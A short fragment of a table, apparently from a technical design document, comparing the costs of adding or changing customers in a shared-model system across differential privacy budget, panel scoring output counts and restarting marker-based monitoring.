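| Differential privacy | None, unless the shared component learns from the new customer | None, if the adapter uses only its own customer's data and the shared component | Retrain the shared component, which adds to the total ε |
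| Panel scores | None before the customer joins, then 11,960 outputs | 11,960 outputs | About 12 million outputs |
| Monitoring | Start a new bet | Restart that customer's bet | Restart every bet and measure again how often the base model produces each marker |
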